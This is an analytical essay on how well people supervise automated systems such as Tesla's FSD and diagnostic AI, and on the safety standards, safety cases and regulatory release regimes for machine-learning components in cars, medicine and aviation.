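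The other investigation raises a harder problem for supervision, because an alert driver may not have had time to act. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In some, the car drove into an intersection against a red light, at least sometimes after stopping for it. In others, it moved into a lane of oncoming traffic with little notice to the driver. By December 2025 NHTSA had 80 reports, and in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) it asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. The answers would help separate the driver's failures from the car's. Tesla's rule that the driver is always responsible does not make that distinction.

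Federal filings list Tesla's Autopilot or FSD as on in three more fatal crashes, but they are heavily redacted and show little about the causes (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

### Clinicians and wrong advice

Doctors are trained to question a diagnosis, and they usually have more time to do so than a driver has to react. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. Nearly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, far more than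 a hospital would tolerate, so the radiologists had more reason than usual to be suspicious.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a larger randomised experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73 percent of the time. Predictions from a good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. The biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points when it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its predictions. Explanations like these are a popular remedy for over-reliance, but the small improvement here could be due to chance.

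Clinicians can trust software too little as well as too much. At the clinics in Nairobi, they disregarded most of the advice that experts thought sound. They need to tell good advice from bad, which takes the skill that the software partly replaces.

There is some evidence that this skill declines. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after.

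The fall is large, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. But doctors were not randomly assigned to work with AI, and the centres were doing many more colonoscopies in the second period, so tired or hurried doctors could account for part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill learned over thousands of procedures. Habit may be a better explanation, if doctors had grown used to a box on the screen showing them where to look. Either way, the finding matters for oversight, because a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided will also notice fewer of those that the software misses.

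### What improves oversight

Carmakers can measure attention better than Tesla's early checks did. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can detect someone reading a phone with a hand on the wheel, though hats, sunglasses or a covered lens may defeat it. Cameras reduce complacency, but they can't detect when a driver is watching the road and still expects the car to brake, as drivers did in the track experiment.

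Design can also keep the driver involved. Autopilot resisted drivers' attempts to steer and switched its steering off when they persisted. The rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed steering. The rivals' approach seems better, because drivers who often make small corrections are still taking part in the driving.

People take over from an automated system better when they have more time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 drivers took to do so in a simulator, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. When the situation wasn't urgent, half the drivers took over within 4.6 seconds of being asked, or 6.1 if they had been reading. The slowest took more than 20. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 130 metres in 4.6 seconds and 180 in 6.1. People react faster in an emergency, though not always well. A system that relies on a person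 to take over must therefore detect problems far ahead, and a system that could do that reliably would need less supervision.

In other work, supervisors can plant test cases. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener whether she caught them. Giving the checker with 50 cases a day one planted error daily would add 2 percent to her work, and she would see an error every day instead of once a month. If this kept her catch rate at 90 percent instead of 30, she would catch six more real errors in every 10,000 cases. After a hundred planted cases, or five months, supervisors would also know her catch rate to within about ten percentage points, while she would need about eight years to see a hundred real errors. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses in the laboratory.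 But planted cases also tend to increase false alarms, hospitals have much less experience with them than airports do, and nobody can safely plant a hazard on a public road.

Another method makes the person think before seeing the machine's answer. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend such "cognitive forcing" steps for decisions with serious consequences, along with a text box where the operator justifies the decision in her own words. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when they had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so a company that follows user feedback may well remove them.

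None of this helps a checker who can't act on what she notices. Kasneci and Kasneci warn of reviewers who lack the time, evidence or authority to overrule a system. A nurse who doubts an alert must be able to set it aside without justifying herself in writing, and a test driver must be able to stop the car without worrying about the schedule. Giving checkers this freedom is probably the cheapest improvement, although few people have measured how many errors it prevents.

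### "A human in the loop"

Companies and governments often answer worries about AI by promising that a person will make the final decision. That establishes who is responsible, but not whether the system is safe. Uber had a person at the wheel in Tempe, and people approved the targets in the campaign that hit the school in Minab. Human checks have a failure rate too, and somebody has to measure it under working conditions. A person's errors, like a second sensor's, overlap with the model's, because glare and dark clothing make it harder for both drivers and cameras to see.

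There is good evidence for the opposite view, that people should not supervise these systems. IIHS notes that supervising a car is monotonous and that many drivers trust driver assistance too much, while Waymo's cars, which nobody supervises, crash much less often than human drivers do. People can also add errors, as Waymo's remote worker did with the school bus. If the inattentive checker above wrongly overruled the model in 1 of every 1,000 cases where it was right, she would introduce about 10 errors per 10,000 cases and catch 3. Whether she would do more harm than good depends on how serious the errors are, since a needless second scan does far less harm than a missed tumour.

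A good record under supervision doesn't show that the supervisor is unnecessary. In November 2026 Tesla began releasing a new version of FSD, which one of its engineers called 25 times safer than the last, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). Tesla had already reported one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD on, compared with one per 660,000 for the average American driver and one per 2.0 million for people driving Teslas themselves with the cars' safety features on. The last figure is the fairer comparison. Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and ten called the statistics misleading marketing, according to Carrier Management (2026).

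Even if the figures were sound, they would measure the car and its driver together. If drivers currently prevent nine of every ten major collisions, the car alone would have one every 600,000 miles, slightly worse than Tesla's average driver. If they prevent three in ten, it would have one every 4.2 million miles. Tesla's plans to let customers' cars drive unsupervised therefore depend on how often the cars would have major collisions without a driver's help, which its safety report doesn't include. Waymo's record is better evidence because its cars drove with nobody at the wheel.

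Removing people also requires a machine that can stop safely by itself. A driverless taxi can usually do this by pulling over at the kerb, but a surgical robot may not be able to in the middle of an operation. Where the machine can't stop safely, the person's job needs to be one that people do well. The Swedish breast-screening trial is a good model because its radiologists gave more attention to the scans that were more likely to show cancer.

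## Safety cases, standards and release rules

Monitors, safety margins and human checkers all let some errors through, so before a release someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Older industries rely on standards and safety cases, neither of which was designed for learned models. Standards set how much evidence a given danger requires. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

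### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that protect people, and many industries have their own versions. It uses safety integrity levels, grades from 1 to 4 that limit how often a protective function may fail. Suppose a chemical tank would overfill about once a year without an automatic shut-off, and its owner will tolerate one spill in 500 years. The shut-off may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it in level 2. For functions that work continuously, such as steering, the levels limit dangerous failures per hour.

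| Level | Dangerous failures per use | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free testing needed for the hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 34,000 years |

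The last column applies the rule of 3/F to the least strict rate at each level, for one machine running day and night. At 25 miles per hour, the American road death rate works out to about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, within the range for level 2. But a car has many functions that could kill someone, so each needs a lower rate.

Nobody can test software for 34,000 years, so the standard treats it differently from hardware. A valve's parts fail at random, at a rate engineers can measure. A software fault is systematic, which means it has a definite cause that remains until somebody changes the design. The standard therefore calls for more rigorous programming methods at each higher level instead of a measured failure rate. This is somewhat circular, since a program counts as level 3 because its makers followed the procedure for level 3.

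Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains why rigorous methods don't carry over to learned models. These methods give confidence only if the way engineers design a program determines what it does. Engineers design how a model learns, but their design doesn't determine what it learns.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, assessed how many of the 83 software methods in ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, apply to machine learning. Without a written specification, about half of the verification and testing methods no longer apply. If there is a specification but people can't interpret the model, three-quarters of the verification methods no longer apply, though nearly all the testing methods still do. A neural network that detects pedestrians has no full specification and can't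 be interpreted, so its makers have to rely on the remaining tests.

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering body, says testing alone is unlikely to demonstrate even the minimum failure rates in current standards. It recommends conventional protection around the model, such as physical guards or a rule-based limit on its outputs. The integrity level then applies mainly to these simpler protections, as in the Simplex design.

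### The newer standards

Several documents try to fill the gap:

- ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), the car standard for malfunctions, grades hazards from A to D, with D the most dangerous.
- ISO 21448 (2022), its counterpart for functional insufficiencies, requires makers to test the dangerous situations they know about and search for ones they don't.
- ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both to machine learning in cars, with more attention to data and tools and less to code.
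- ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes how to use AI inside a safety function, how to protect people from AI-controlled equipment with conventional functions, and how to use AI in designing safety functions. It is a technical report and sets no requirements.
- UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) requires a safety case for autonomous products. The latest edition added self-driving trucks.

The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date for the next one. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft sorts AI software into three classes. It covers Class I software, which engineers can check with existing methods. It covers Class II software, which needs extra methods, only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover Class III software,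 for which nobody has adequate methods, although the hardware running that software can still have an integrity level.

A deep network that detects pedestrians in camera images presumably belongs in class II or III. Part of TS 22440 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, so even the class II rules may not be complete when the new edition appears.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a more basic criticism of ISO/PAS 8800. The standard assumes that someone has already turned the tolerable risk for the whole car into target error rates for the model, and there is no agreed way to do that for cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over.

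### A safety case for one claim

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is true or false, evidence as something like a test result, and an argument as the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

Take the claim that a car detects pedestrians in daylight well enough. Nobody can check it until "well enough" has a number. Borg and colleagues set such numbers for their emergency brake, which runs in a simulator and backs up a human driver. Within 50 metres, the detector may miss a pedestrian in at most 7 percent of pictures. In 99 percent of runs of five consecutive pictures, or half a second of video, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once. With targets like these, the claim breaks down as follows:

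| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the targets keeps the risk tolerable | A calculation from missed pedestrians to deaths | The targets may be too lax |
| The test pictures resemble the daylight scenes the car will meet | Records of where, when and how a separate team collected them | Scenes that nobody thought to collect (**weakest step**) |
| The detector meets the targets on pictures it was not trained on | Test results, split by distance, clothing and age | A good average may hide a bad group |
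| The car brakes in time once the detector reports a person | Calculations and track tests with dummies | The track covers few situations |
| The car notices when it is no longer daylight | Tests at dusk and in tunnels | The light check may fail too |

The first sub-claim needs care because a detector's misses may not be independent. If they were, a detector that missed 7 percent of pictures would miss the same person five times in a row only about once in 600,000 runs. But a person whose clothes match the background may be hard to detect in every picture. The target for runs of five pictures only partly solves this problem, because it allows one run in 100 to fail. A detector that missed one pedestrian in 100 in every picture could pass both targets.

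Suppose a car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 100,000 miles, and one in ten of the pedestrians it fails to detect dies. If it missed one pedestrian in 100, it would cause a death every 100 million miles. This fault alone would then kill people at about the overall death rate on American roads. Borg and colleagues could defend looser targets because their system has a driver who can also brake. A driverless car would need a stricter target or a second kind of sensor.

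The makers can solve that problem before release if they do the arithmetic and spend the money. But the sub-claim about test pictures rests on the kind of assumption that, according to the National Academies committee, nobody can check before deployment. Restricting the claim to daylight helps, but there can still be low sun, people in costumes and people lying in the road. Borg and colleagues made their pictures in a simulator, which they found especially limiting for examples of things that are not pedestrians.

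Unlike a single accuracy figure, a written safety case lets a reviewer see which sub-claim to challenge, though writing it out doesn't make the overall claim true.

### AMLAS and Waymo's case

The best-developed method for building such a case is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, developed at the University of York. It has six stages, which for the pedestrian detector would go like this:

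1. Define the car, its surroundings and the hazards to which the detector could contribute.
2. Turn the car's safety requirements into targets for the detector.
3. Specify and collect the data, keeping the final test pictures away from training.
4. Train the model and record the choices made along the way.
5. Test the model on the pictures kept back.
6. Install it and check that the whole car still meets its safety requirements.

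Each stage produces part of the argument, and the team returns to an earlier stage if a result is bad. If stage 5 shows that the detector misses people in low sun, the team may add a requirement at stage 2 and collect more pictures at stage 3.

AMLAS also provides argument templates. These save work, but Paterson and colleagues warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025) that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. AMLAS covers models trained once on labelled examples, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to systems that learn by trial and error. AMLAS is laborious to apply. It prescribes 34 documents and other items, and Borg and colleagues produced a large safety case for a brake that worked only on simulated country roads.

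Paterson and colleagues don't cover language models, which pose a further difficulty for safety cases. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that companies often build products on someone else's model, which the owner may change without notice. A clinic's safety case for a medical chatbot could therefore go out of date overnight without the clinic knowing.

Waymo described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023). The top claim is that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. The case divides hazards into those from the car's hardware and architecture, its driving behaviour, and the running of the service, such as a car getting stranded. A follow-up, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), sets out a dozen criteria for approving a new software release, including predicted collisions, obedience to traffic rules and behaviour around pedestrians and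 cyclists. Separate criteria are a strength because a release that was safer on average but worse for cyclists could still fail.

Waymo has published its method for approving releases but not the full evidence behind each one, so outsiders can't check whether a particular release should have been approved. Waymo approved at least one release that it should have rejected, which made its cars drive past stopped school buses.

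### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson made the best-known criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She thinks engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case, completed not long before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. He also criticised the case's independent adviser for failing to do the job properly.

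Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", making them short and having the people who run the system write them. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask writers to look for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim could be false, and to answer each one. UL 4600, which Philip Koopman did much to write, lists many hazards and pitfalls that a maker must address or explain leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment.

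These changes should help catch honest oversights. In the pedestrian case, a list might lead the team to consider people in wheelchairs, and a reviewer looking for defeaters would ask about the one pedestrian in 100. A safety case can also include Leveson's preferred approach of searching for ways the system could cause harm. The alternatives aren't free of bias either, because a company working through a checklist of prescribed tests also wants to pass.

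The replies are weaker on incentives. The company that writes the case usually profits from the release and often pays the assessor, and a list of reasons the case might be wrong won't stop managers who have already announced a launch date. The remedy is a reviewer who can refuse the release, and whether a reviewer has that power depends on who controls the release.

### Who controls release

Regulators differ in what they require before release, and all of them rely on some information afterwards:

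| Regime | Before release | Failure data after release |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Regulator certifies the design | Required: makers report dangerous failures |
| US medical devices | FDA reviews most AI devices by comparison with existing ones | Required: deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |
| Utah's prescribing pilot | State approves the pilot, and doctors check the first patients | Doctors check a weekly sample of decisions |
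| US cars | Makers certify their own cars | Required: certain crashes of automated cars, and safety defects |
| EU high-risk AI | Maker must show that it meets the Act's requirements | Will be required: monitoring and reports of serious incidents |

Aviation is the strictest sector and has moved slowly with learned components. The first usable guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, covered only systems that assist a person, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). The next version, published in March 2024 and cited in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), added systems that share work with a person. This caution does little harm where conventional software already flies aircraft well, but the same caution in road traffic might lead to many avoidable deaths.

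Makers of medical AI want to keep improving a model after regulators approve it. Since a 2022 change in US law, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the risks involved. If the FDA agrees, the maker can release those updates without a new application. Setting the tests in advance makes it harder for the maker to pick one that the new version happens to pass.

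If a plan allows each update to be one percentage point less accurate than the previous version, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points without breaking the rules. A sensible plan would compare every update with the original. Even then, a plan can't cover side effects that nobody anticipated, which retraining sometimes causes.

Utah is trying a staged release of an AI that prescribes acne treatments. The pilot began on 5 October 2026 and lets Nolla Health's AI prescribe to new patients from a short list of creams and similar products, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

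If the AI made a harmful choice for one patient in 200, the physicians would have a 61 percent chance of seeing no such choice among the first 100 patients, but only an 8 percent chance among the first 500. If they found none in 500, they could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 0.6 percent. That seems adequate for acne creams, but a state would need many more patients before loosening control of a drug that could kill. The physicians would also need to judge each case before seeing the AI's choice, or automation bias could hide some errors. Reviewing a decision doesn't show what happened to the patient, so somebody should also follow up the bad reactions.

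American regulators don't approve cars before sale, so they rely mostly on recalls. Recalls work well for a fault that appears early and harmlessly, and a company can update thousands of cars within days, but they work badly for a rare fault whose first sign is a death. States can also require permits, as California does for driverless cars.

The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test, keep records and allow human oversight. The Act's high-risk uses include dispatching ambulances and operating parts of the power grid. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission had argued that companies couldn't comply while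 the technical standards were unfinished, which is a fair point given the state of the standards described above. Cars and aircraft mostly come under separate EU laws.

Of these regimes, aviation comes closest to measuring a failure rate, because airlines also record their flight hours. Federal reports on medical devices and driverless cars do not include a similar count of use.

Data from real use can also test the weakest step of a safety case. Under UL 4600, makers should attach measurable indicators to their claims and monitor those indicators after release. For the pedestrian detector, the cars could log each person-sized object that the lidar detected and the camera model missed. If this happened in one of every 50 encounters when the tests had predicted one in 1,000, the test pictures did not represent real road conditions, and the company could find that out before anybody died.
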